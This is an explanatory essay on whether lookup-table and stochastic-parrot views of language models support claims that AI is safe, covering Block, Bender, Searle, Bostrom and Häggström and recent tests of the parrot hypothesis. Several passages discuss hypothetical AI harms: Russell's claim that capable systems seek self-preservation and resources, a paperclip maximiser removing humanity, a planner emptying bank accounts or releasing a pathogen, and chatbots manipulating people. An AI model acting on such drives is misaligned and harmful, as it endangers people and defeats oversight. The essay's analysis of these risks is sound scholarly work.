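# What lookup-table and stochastic-parrot views of language models predict for AI risk

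## What the lookup-table and stochastic-parrot views say

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers to almost any question, and people disagree sharply about what goes on inside them. Deflationary views deny that a model understands, reasons or has goals, and explain its output by something simpler. Two such views often come up in arguments about AI risk. The lookup-table view holds that a model answers by retrieving stored responses, exactly or approximately. The stochastic-parrot view ("stochastic" means governed by chance) holds that a model strings words together using statistics about how they combine, without reference to meaning.

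If either view is right, some fears about AI look misplaced, because a machine that repeats old text seems unlikely to invent weapons and even less likely to plot. How much of this follows depends on the details of each view, and the two views are rather different.

### How a language model learns and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, breaks "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic.

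In next-token prediction, training begins with random weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This is written P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the penalty slightly smaller, and the process repeats over billions of steps and often trillions of words.

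The result is a base model, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as good at continuing text plausibly and unreliable at following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, or train it further, first on example prompts with good responses. The next step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that the second network scores highly.

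A trained model generates text by computing probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The weights stay fixed throughout. Everything the model retains from its training text is stored in those weights, and it can't look up documents unless a product adds web search.

The dispute is over how a language model's weights store what it learned. They could encode entire passages, statistics about which words follow which, or rules that also apply to sentences nobody has written. The training procedure does not determine which of these a model learns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that knowing which task a network learned reveals little about how the network does it.

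### Block's machine

The purest lookup table in the literature is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. The paper argues against the idea that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways. Block started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He restated the test as a definition of conversational intelligence, the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this definition but is plainly unintelligent.

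Block imagined a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers goes through them and records on tape the ones that read as conversations in which one party always talks sense. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine types the fourth sentence of a string that begins with A, B, C. This continues until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but any wit in the conversation is the programmers', and Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

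He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet only one might be intelligent. He also gave an everyday example, in which Jones seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves to the other board.

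Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. By his rough estimate, if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred, the machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. That is a fair reply, but it leaves open how any real machine works. Block also denied that every machine merely borrows its makers' intelligence. He thought a machine with general means of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. Anyone who uses his argument to conclude that ChatGPT lacks intelligence therefore has to show that ChatGPT works like his lookup table.

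Millière and Buckner's 2024 introduction treats the suggestion that GPT-4 works like a lookup table as a null hypothesis, to be assumed until evidence refutes it. They give two reasons it might be true. The training text covers a significant part of the internet, and in experiments neural networks have memorised the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there was no principle to learn. GPT-4 might then be reproducing its training samples, approximately and sometimes exactly. Their 2026 survey explains that the literal version fails because models, although they memorise some sequences word for word, also produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Only the approximate version of the lookup-table view is therefore worth arguing about.

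### From form to meaning

The stochastic-parrot view starts from a theory of language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form here is the string of characters. They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, roughly what the speaker wants to get across. Training text contains forms, but not the intents behind them or the things in the world that the intents concern. They argued that a system trained only on text therefore cannot learn how forms relate to intents, however much text it gets.

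They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never been on land, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It later cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and it may also respond well to news of a home-made coconut catapult, because congratulations suit most announcements. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can no longer pass for the person it replaced.

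The argument depends heavily on its definition of meaning, which philosophers have disputed. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), summarise two replies. Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations among concepts, which text might convey without any contact with the objects. Mandelkern and Linzen note that people can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because they belong to a community whose use of the name traces back to him. On this view, whether a model can refer to Shakespeare depends on whether it belongs to that community, which we can't determine from form alone.

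Bender and Koller wrote about systems trained only to predict strings, so their argument does not strictly cover a chatbot that has also learned from human rankings. But Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the rankings determine whether a chatbot's text is meaningful, since models trained without them also write text that appears meaningful.

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) restated the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and gave it its lasting image, the parrot. They define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed in training, using probabilities about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They argue that the coherence comes from readers, who interpret text by imagining who wrote it and why, even when nobody wrote it. The definition was part of a larger case against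 ever bigger models, on grounds that included biased output and energy use.

Critics often describe the stochastic parrot as a counting machine, and Beckmann and Queloz spell out the comparison. An older kind of program, the n-gram model, counts how often "The best pet is a" comes before "dog" and how often before "cat", and turns the counts into probabilities. On the deflationary view, a modern model does the same on an unprecedented scale. This is a little cruder than what Bender and colleagues wrote, because they noted that n-gram models usually look back five words or fewer, while newer models stay on topic for paragraphs.

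### Milder relatives

Several similar accounts are often grouped with these two. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. A database returns the record that matches the query, whereas a language model rebuilds something like its training text one token at a time, and the result may not match any stored text. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a related view that models interpolate between memorised examples. On this view, models succeed at tasks that resemble the training data and become unreliable on other tasks. Its supporters cite cases in which a trivial rewording makes performance collapse.

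Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea that models are like libraries, which they call bibliotechnism. On this account a model is a cultural technology, like a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Bibliotechnism seems to have trouble explaining how new text can be meaningful, since a new sentence, unlike a photocopy of a biography, has no original to take its meaning from. They answer that a new sentence can inherit its meaning in pieces. For example, a program that swaps one name for another could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words and structure both come from sentences that people wrote.

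Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own defence. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, and who is evidently Robespierre. If the name was new, no earlier text used it for him, so the model cannot have copied the reference. One solution is to grant the model beliefs and intentions in a thin sense, in which a system has them whenever they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald do not insist on this solution, and they do not claim that models are conscious or intelligent.

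Others like the library comparison and mean it partly as a compliment. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in 2025 that language models are cultural and social technologies, not "intelligent, autonomous agents" on the way to artificial general intelligence. Farrell repeats the quoted phrase in Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Shalizi credits the idea to Gopnik in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025).

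In a later talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) sums up what the models do as "information retrieval and synthesis". The synthesis matters as much as the retrieval. Models learn formulas such as genres, templates and stock plots, and generate text from them. Shalizi adds that a good deal of human culture works the same way. In the full slides, which the economist Brad DeLong reposted under the same title, Shalizi says that a model "produces stuff it could never have memorized", but denies that it has original, problem-solving intelligence.

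So only the exact lookup table rules out new text. Block's tape can yield only sentences that the programmers put on it, but a parrot that stitches fragments together can produce new ones, as can a library of the kind Lederman and Mahowald describe. The real disagreement is over new content. On the library account, cultural technologies pass on existing information and are not the source of new ideas. But new text is harder to separate from new ideas than it looks, because if one article reports that A causes B and another that B causes C, a sentence stitched from the two may state a truth that nobody had written down.

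### Claims about nature and claims about limits

A claim about nature concerns what a model is and leaves open what it can do. A claim about limits is that a model cannot do some observable thing, so a test can refute it. The two are easy to confuse. Bender and colleagues make one of each in a single sentence of their introduction, writing that language models "are not performing natural language understanding" and that they "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form".

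The remark about understanding is a claim about nature. No exam result would overturn it, since the same paper allows that a model might "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. The remark about tasks is a claim about limits, provided that someone specifies beforehand which tasks need more than form. The octopus story gives one such task, advising someone on how to fight off a bear with sticks, which is supposed to be beyond the octopus. Block's machine shows that a claim about nature need not imply a limit on what a system can do, since the machine has the intelligence of a toaster but can handle any conversation for an hour.

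Most arguments that play down AI risk start from a claim about what language models are and conclude that this limits what they can do. Four are common enough to discuss separately. One, about hazardous knowledge, is that a model which only returns or recombines human writing cannot give anyone a dangerous method that people have not already written down. Bender and colleagues come close to this in a passing remark about users who ask for "dangerous knowledge" (their example is tax avoidance advice). They say these users get text that is not credible in itself and at most offers clues for a better search.

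On these views, a language model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so it will not pursue goals, or deceive or resist people to achieve them. They also imply that a model can only echo the attitudes in its training text, so anything wrong with its values was already wrong with the text. Finally, a system that recombines its sources should never get far beyond them, so larger models and more data will stop improving its abilities before it reaches general intelligence.

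## Whether a system that understands nothing can still be dangerous

Each of those four arguments puts a limit on what language models can do. Another argument, which assumes no such limit, is that nobody needs to fear a machine without real understanding or desire, because it cannot want to hurt anyone. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version in October 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review of two books. One was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity.

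### Searle's argument

Searle starts by dividing the features of the world into those that exist whatever anyone thinks, which he calls observer independent, and those that depend on people's attitudes, which he calls observer relative. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives mountains and molecules as examples of the first kind, and money and marriage as examples of the second.

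Searle groups machine computation with money and marriage, as things that depend on how people regard them. When a person adds 2 and 2, the adding really happens in that person's mind. A pocket calculator just goes through a series of electrical states, which count as adding only because people read them as numbers. Searle wrote that what happens in the calculator has "no psychological reality at all", in a passage that appears in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017).

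Searle's next premise comes from the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in messages, and he follows the instructions to produce replies that a fluent speaker might have written, without understanding a word. Searle concludes that following formal rules is not enough for understanding, and formal rules are all that a computer program has.

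He applied this to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He argued that a player has to be conscious of playing, and that Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so it did not literally play chess.

Searle judged that superintelligent computers rising up "all by themselves" were "not a real danger". He argued that a computer would need beliefs, desires and motivations to set out on its own to destroy humanity, and that computers have none of these because they are not conscious. He did allow that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. He also thought that engineers might one day build a conscious artificial brain, but it would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, just as an artificial heart has to pump blood and not merely simulate pumping.

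Searle anticipated the objection that behaviour might be all that matters, and he agreed that it often is. If a computer can fly a plane or drive a car, he saw no reason to care whether it is conscious. But he argued that people who fear a maliciously motivated superintelligence are afraid of malice, so their fear is justified only if the malice is real, which it can't be without consciousness.

Levine was among the readers who found this convincing, and concluded in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that the best computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs, because they won't want anything. The comparison leaves out the relevant difference, which is that computers already process information and control other systems, while tables do neither. By Levine's own account, brains do both of these things as well as generating consciousness.

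### Malice and damage

Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice, although Searle is right that simulated malice is not malice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* cites two passages in *Superintelligence* that Searle's review never mentions. In one, Bostrom takes no position on whether a superintelligence would be conscious. In the other, he says that whether it has "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) seems irrelevant to the book's concerns.

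The same essay quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who fears advanced AI because it could be very good at making decisions, not because of any "spooky emergent consciousness". Such a machine picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the scores its designers gave the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is.

Designers may leave something out of the score. If the score depends on only some of the variables that affect the outcome, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for even a tiny gain in score. A program that maximises a factory's output, for example, has no reason to limit pollution if pollution doesn't affect its score. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.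 This argument doesn't require the machine to feel or understand anything.

Software can cause serious harm without any motive. In 2012, as MIRI recounts, an ordinary bug in trading code at the firm Knight Capital led to millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million.

The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further and grants Searle's whole Chinese room argument. *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* starts from Searle's concession that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. If Searle is right, this duplicate has no real beliefs or desires, but it must still contain structures that play the same role in producing behaviour. Häggström calls them z-beliefs and z-desires, where "z" stands for "zombie", the philosophers' term for a being that acts like a person but has no inner experience.

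A human can form a new desire, such as to see Manchester United win the league or to wipe out humanity. The duplicate can therefore form the matching z-desire and will act on it just as the human would. Searle has to accept this or withdraw his concession.

Brain duplicates are a long way off, so Häggström adds an example from existing technology. A chess program tunes itself by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the settings that win. It may end up assigning a high value to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file. It then tends to move its rooks there, although no one programmed it to. The program still beats its opponent even if this tendency is only a z-desire.

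Häggström also applies the prefix to Bostrom's example of a machine that is built to make as many paperclips as possible and works out that people will get in its way. He asks why this machine couldn't form a z-desire to get rid of humanity if a chess program can form a z-desire about rooks without supervision. The same reply applies to the idea that a chatbot merely plays a character who has desires, since an action taken in character has the same effects as one that comes from a real desire.

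Searle's own first premise is that the electrical states inside a machine are observer independent. Those states turn a motor or send a payment, so any damage they cause doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them. Searle could still answer that the z-desires, like all machine computation, exist only relative to an observer, but that would give no reassurance about the damage.

Häggström rebuts the claim that a system that understands nothing must be safe. He has not shown that any particular machine will form a harmful z-desire, and a language model is neither a copy of a brain nor a chess program. Whether a language model would form a harmful z-desire depends on how people build and train it.

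Four years before Searle's review, the philosopher David Chalmers had avoided this dispute in *The Singularity* (2010), which assesses the argument that machines smarter than people would design still smarter ones, leading to superintelligence. Chalmers knew that Searle and Block would deny that such machines had minds or intelligence. He thinks they are wrong, but for this argument he defined intelligence by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. If a system's outputs appear superintelligent, he wrote, it will have a "transformative impact" on the world whether or not it is truly conscious or intelligent. This doesn't establish whether the impact would be good or bad, and Chalmers listed both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results.

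### A lookup table that acts

Block's machine is a good test of whether a system that understands nothing can be dangerous, because it matches an intelligent speaker by construction, yet few people think it is intelligent. It only talks, but the same design could control actions.

Suppose a dangerous planning program has real understanding and desires by any standard. Let h be the history of everything it has observed and done, and let π(h) be its next action. Programmers with unlimited time could list every possible history up to some length and record π(h) beside each one, producing a table T with T(h) = π(h) for every listed history. If the planner acts partly at random, the table can store the probability of each action instead.

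If the table replaces the planner, it starts with the same history and so takes the same first action. What happens next depends on the action and not on the reasons behind it, so that is also the same, or at least has the same probabilities. The histories therefore still match at the second step, and the same argument applies to every later step the table covers. So if the planner would have emptied a bank account or released a pathogen in those steps, the table would too.

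The one gap in this reasoning is that someone might open the machine, find a lookup table inside and treat the machine differently. That wouldn't undo anything the machine had already done.

Real lookup tables are harmless because of their limits, not because they lack understanding. A table covering every possible hour-long conversation would be far too large to build. Any table that engineers could build would lack entries for most situations, and it would fail at the first one its makers hadn't foreseen. It could also contain a dangerous plan only if somebody had already worked that plan out.

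Concluding that a language model is safe because it understands nothing requires two further premises. The first is that a system without understanding cannot do some particular thing, such as carry out a long plan in unfamiliar circumstances. The second is that serious harm requires that ability. Searle cannot easily defend the first premise, because he conceded that a program might match everything a brain outwardly does.

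MIRI concedes in its essay that nobody can rule out that a machine would need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do. If so, a machine without it could not plan that well. But researchers can check for this limit by testing how well a machine plans, and the results would matter for safety whatever one believed about consciousness.

### "It's just a chatbot"

A few months after ChatGPT came out, the economics writer Noah Smith gave the argument its popular form. His Noahpinion post on large language models (LLMs), *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), has the subtitle "It's just a chatbot, dude." Smith compares chatbots to the old gag with a fake hand in a sleeve. We see a hand and assume there is an arm, and we hear good conversation and assume there is a humanlike intelligence behind it.

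This resembles Searle's argument, but most of Smith's essay is about the limits of language models. Smith argued that they run only when a person prompts them, take in only a narrow kind of input, and could not get into a banking system unless somebody built them to. If a chatbot taught terrorists to make a weapon, he argued, it would have taken the method from the web, books or papers, where a determined search would also have found it. He granted that the chatbot might be twice as fast as Google, but didn't think this would matter to humanity's survival. He accepted that a chatbot might also talk people into something catastrophic, but argued that cults and despots already do that, and that earlier bad advice from chatbots would have made everyone wary.

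These are better arguments than Searle's because evidence can count against them. Some also go out of date. Smith wrote that engineers might one day give an AI many more inputs and let it think continuously. Developers have since moved in that direction with agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, so that their outputs become actions. His argument about weapons depends on models supplying only what a search would turn up, and on speed and convenience making little difference.

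A chatbot that only produces text could still be dangerous. Häggström (2023) noted in a talk, *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, that an AI without robots can still act on the world through people if it is good enough at manipulating them. Influencing people does not take understanding. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and giving stock responses. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Her reaction is a long way from being persuaded to do harm, but the program was far simpler than a language model.

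Smith wrote that artificial general intelligence might kill us all if anyone ever builds it. He denied only that language models were an example of it or clearly a step towards it. So a person can take a low view of language models and still fear more advanced AI. One reader commented under Noahpinion's essay that this was already the usual position among people who work on AI safety, and that they worried less about the chatbots of the time than about how fast the field was moving, how recklessly companies were competing and how hard the systems were to control.

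Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had also reviewed, agreed in a letter to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know anything, and called them "no cleverer than a toaster". But he said that they outperform people in more and more tasks because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. He thought the pressing problem was what these surroundings enable such machines to do.

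### What survives of Searle's position

Searle's argument does not prove that AI is safe, but it still bears on who is to blame for harm. If a machine has no intentions, it can't be guilty of anything, and responsibility stays with the people who built it, sold it or used it. Ned O'Gorman warns in The Hedgehog Review that people already treat computers as though they had beliefs and desires. That habit could make it easier for a company to blame its software for decisions the company made. But holding people responsible does not necessarily prevent harm, because they may not foresee what the machine will do, just as the programmers in Häggström's chess example did not foresee where the rooks would go.

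Consciousness also matters for how people should treat machines because, according to MIRI's essay, a conscious machine's welfare would count morally. In the essay's comparison with bears, hikers don't need to know whether bears are conscious to predict what they will do, but the answer affects how people should treat them.

Searle's emphasis on inner processes is most useful for predicting what a system will do in unfamiliar cases. He wrote that if the processes inside an artificial brain are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Hibbard is right about where the danger lies, but testers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, and to predict the rest they need some idea of what produces it. A student who knows a subject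 and a table of a thousand stored answers may get the same score on those thousand questions, but the table can't answer any others.

Someone who thinks a model mostly retrieves stored text has reason to expect it to fail at unfamiliar tasks, including harmful ones. The same reasoning applies to good behaviour. When a person is careful in conversation, we expect them to be careful in situations we haven't seen, because people's care usually comes from an attitude. If a model has no such attitude, a careful answer in a test is weaker evidence that it will be careful in a situation nobody tested.

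## Whether the views make predictions that could fail

A view about what language models lack helps a risk assessment only if it rules out something the models might do. Critics who deny that models understand don't always mean to rule anything out. For example, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) argues that a system isn't intelligent just because it performs a task we associate with intelligence, even if it does so flawlessly.

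That claim is about the nature of the system. Like Block's conclusion that his lookup-table machine has no intelligence, it leaves open whether the system could also perform a dangerous task flawlessly, so it gives no reason to think the system is safe.

Bender and Inie also make a forecast when they write that describing software in human terms "over-sells a system which is likely to under-deliver". Evidence could prove this forecast wrong, so it is the kind of claim that might reassure people, but it needs its own support.

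Bender made both kinds of claim again in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026). She said there is no mind behind a chatbot's text. She also called it a fantasy that AI will kill everyone or solve every problem, since both stories assume that companies have built all-powerful machines or are about to. She may be right that companies are not close to building such machines, but the lack of a mind is no evidence for this, because how close they are depends on what their machines can do.

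Bender said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random (*Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, The Student Life). Taken literally, this claim is easy to test, because guessing gets about 25% on an exam with four options per question. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many academic subjects, according to figures collected in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026). Some of the questions may have been in its training text, but answers it remembered wouldn't be correct by chance either.

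On a more charitable reading, nothing in the process aims at truth, so a correct answer is a kind of luck even if it happens 86% of the time. The exam score isn't evidence against that claim, but we can't use the claim to predict how often a model will be right, which is what matters if someone asks it for dangerous instructions.

### Turning the phrase into a hypothesis

David Manheim argues in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) that the parrot critique is refuted on some readings and valid on others, and that confusion persists because nobody defined the critique clearly. He adds that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 parrot paper, has since written that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots. If she means to exclude every system built around a model, the description doesn't cover agents, which are the subject of most fears about AI acting by itself.

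Zimmerman and colleagues tested one reading. Their strong stochastic parrot hypothesis is that surface statistics can explain everything a model does. Surface statistics include which tokens tend to follow each other or appear together, and simple patterns of grammar.

The hypothesis is hard to test because a sensible answer is usually also a statistically likely one. The researchers therefore wrote rules for invented languages whose correct output is statistically unlikely and looks bizarre next to ordinary text. They described each rule in plain English without showing any correct output. A model that follows only surface statistics should drift back towards familiar text, while one that uses the meaning of the instructions should move towards the bizarre output.

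They tried seven rules on GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen. They ran Qwen both with and without written reasoning before its answer and count the two settings as separate models, which makes five. With 50 outputs per model for each rule, the total is 1,750.

To check whether the answers might already be in the training text, they also searched eight large collections of such text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts. Then they gave 12 versions of the translation prompts to an n-gram program that had counted the sequences in those collections. It predicted a token from the right answer for only one version, and for none when word order was taken into account.

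Another test compared stories written from three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same thing but also listed letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models just echo their prompts, the two prompts with the list should produce similar text. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of letter pairs in the ordinary story and 57% in the invented language. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning had similar gaps, but Llama's outputs for the two prompts did not differ reliably. The gaps rule out simple echoing, but they don't isolate the cause because the prompts also differed in other ways.

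In the double-verb task, the models had to put an irrelevant verb beside every main verb and mark it with the ending -qw. Neighbouring verbs in English usually have related meanings, so surface statistics favour a related verb. In one version of the rule, the extra verb was described only as irrelevant, while a stricter version specified that its meaning should be unrelated and feel random. The researchers measured relatedness by cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent two words and is near 0 when the words are unrelated. Under the stricter rule, the similarity fell for all five models, but they also marked fewer verbs correctly.

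The hardest rules involved translating between two invented systems. The endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in one system, but the future, past and present in the other, so a model that copies an ending gets the tense wrong. There were about 15 such constraints. A harder version had about 17, and its answer was mostly numerals and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt.

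On the easier version, all five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. On the harder version, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity to the correct answer of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o was next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen with reasoning occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

Beating random strings is weak evidence against the parrot view, because a parrot that echoed pieces of the prompt would also beat them on the easier translation. The exact matches are much stronger evidence, because it's hard to see how a model could satisfy 15 unfamiliar constraints at once using only statistics about which tokens go together.

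The paper is a preprint that reports the first half of a project. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only an existence proof that some outputs need more than surface statistics to explain them. They don't claim that models reason or understand as people do, or that outputs can show what happens inside a model. But they say the hypothesis fails even for base models, which seems a little strong, because Llama was the only base model and the best evidence from Llama comes from the double verbs.

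These results fit a weaker version of the parrot view fairly well. The models did worse as the correct output moved further from familiar text, and most of them failed almost completely when they had to write in numerals and punctuation. It is reasonable to expect a model to be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, but no longer to assume that it will fail at every one.

### Arguing from failures and from origins

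*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways of arguing that a model lacks some mental capacity. Two of its four authors work at Google, which sells language models, but readers can judge the arguments without trusting the authors.

Under the robustness strategy, failures to generalise count as evidence against real ability. Suppose a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will start to suspect that the student memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes the wording, real ability is no longer the best explanation of its success.

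Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle, but they think people apply it too quickly, because a model may have an ability and still fail for some other reason. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. This is a problem with the form of the input more than with the ability to count.

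People also make systematic mistakes on tasks they are able to do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", though Noah built the Ark. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving that answer even when the riddle said that the mother was dead. One commentator took this as proof of "pure regurgitation", but Grzankowski and colleagues think it looks more like the mistake about Moses.

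It is also hard to decide what counts as a fair test. If changing the names in a puzzle doesn't make it new, the critic has to say how much change would. People, too, do better on problems in a familiar form, so the critic must also say which departures from human performance show that an ability is missing and which are just differences.

These objections matter less for risk than for the question of whether models have minds. A model that can't carry out a dangerous plan is safe in that respect, whatever the reason, but the reason affects how long it stays safe. If a model miscounts letters because of how it receives words, a simple counting program will fix the problem, but there may be no easy fix if it can't reason about unfamiliar cases.

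Grzankowski and colleagues call the other approach the etiological strategy because it argues from a model's causal history. One version holds that a model's training or mechanism already explains its output, so we don't need to credit the model with beliefs or reasoning. They reply that this works only if that explanation competes with one that cites mental states, and is the better of the two. Often the two don't compete. For example, few people think that describing someone's neurons shows that the person didn't reason. Similarly, predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so a model could have learned arithmetic through training on next-token prediction.

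They concede that the strategy works better against claims of consciousness. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any experiences.

Another version holds that a model has the wrong kind of history to understand anything. Examples are the octopus argument and the claim by Bender and colleagues that a model's text isn't grounded in "any model of the world" or of the reader's state of mind. Their reason is that the training data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a network might learn to represent what people think because doing so helps it predict what they write. Training on human preferences might push it further in that direction. Researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether it has learned this, because its training history doesn't settle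 the matter.

### "It only predicts tokens"

The most popular argument from causal history is that a language model only predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues object that this explanation fits any output, so it doesn't help to predict what a model will do. Suppose a model passes a test of whether it can keep track of what people believe. It may have a general ability to do this, or it may have matched the test to similar ones in its training text. These possibilities lead to different predictions about how it will do on the next test, but the model predicts tokens in either case. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the argument to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which is true of everything people do and so doesn't help to predict any of it.

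The mathematics also shows how little the phrase excludes. A next-token predictor gives a whole text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts can be written as a series of probabilities for each next word given the words so far. This includes the distribution of texts a physicist might type. A model that matched the physicist's probabilities exactly would produce new physics as often as the physicist does. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't limit what a model can write any more than typing one letter at a time limits a person.

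Real models are far from perfect predictors, and there may be firm limits on what they can learn from text or compute before each token. Those would be good reasons to expect a model to fail at something, but they are further claims that need separate arguments.

### How far a result should move us

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. To get the new odds on the hypothesis, we should multiply the odds we gave it before seeing the result by this ratio.

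Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to use only surface statistics or to use more abstract rules. They plan to test it on one hard translation like those in the invented-language study. Before the test, they estimate that the chance of an exact match is 1% if the model uses only surface statistics and 20% if it uses abstract rules. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) An exact match would then be 20 times as likely if the model uses abstract rules, so getting one would move the odds in favour of abstract rules from 1:1 to 20:1, or a credence of about 95%.

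If the model fails, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24, in favour of surface statistics. Credence in surface statistics rises only from 50% to 55%, because failure was likely under both hypotheses. A single failure on a hard task is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. Failure on a task that should be easy for any system with the ability would be much stronger evidence.

Multiplying by 20 again for each further match from the same model would be a mistake, because a single leak of the answer into the training text could explain all the matches.

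Suppose the person replaces "surface statistics" with "pattern matching at any level of abstraction". Following a complicated rule then counts as matching a very abstract pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues say that nearly everything in their paper is pattern matching in this sense. The broad hypothesis therefore assigns a 20% chance to an exact match and 80% to a failure, just as its rival does. The ratio is 1 whatever happens, so the odds don't change. The hypothesis can't be wrong, but it gives no reason to expect a model to fail at anything dangerous.

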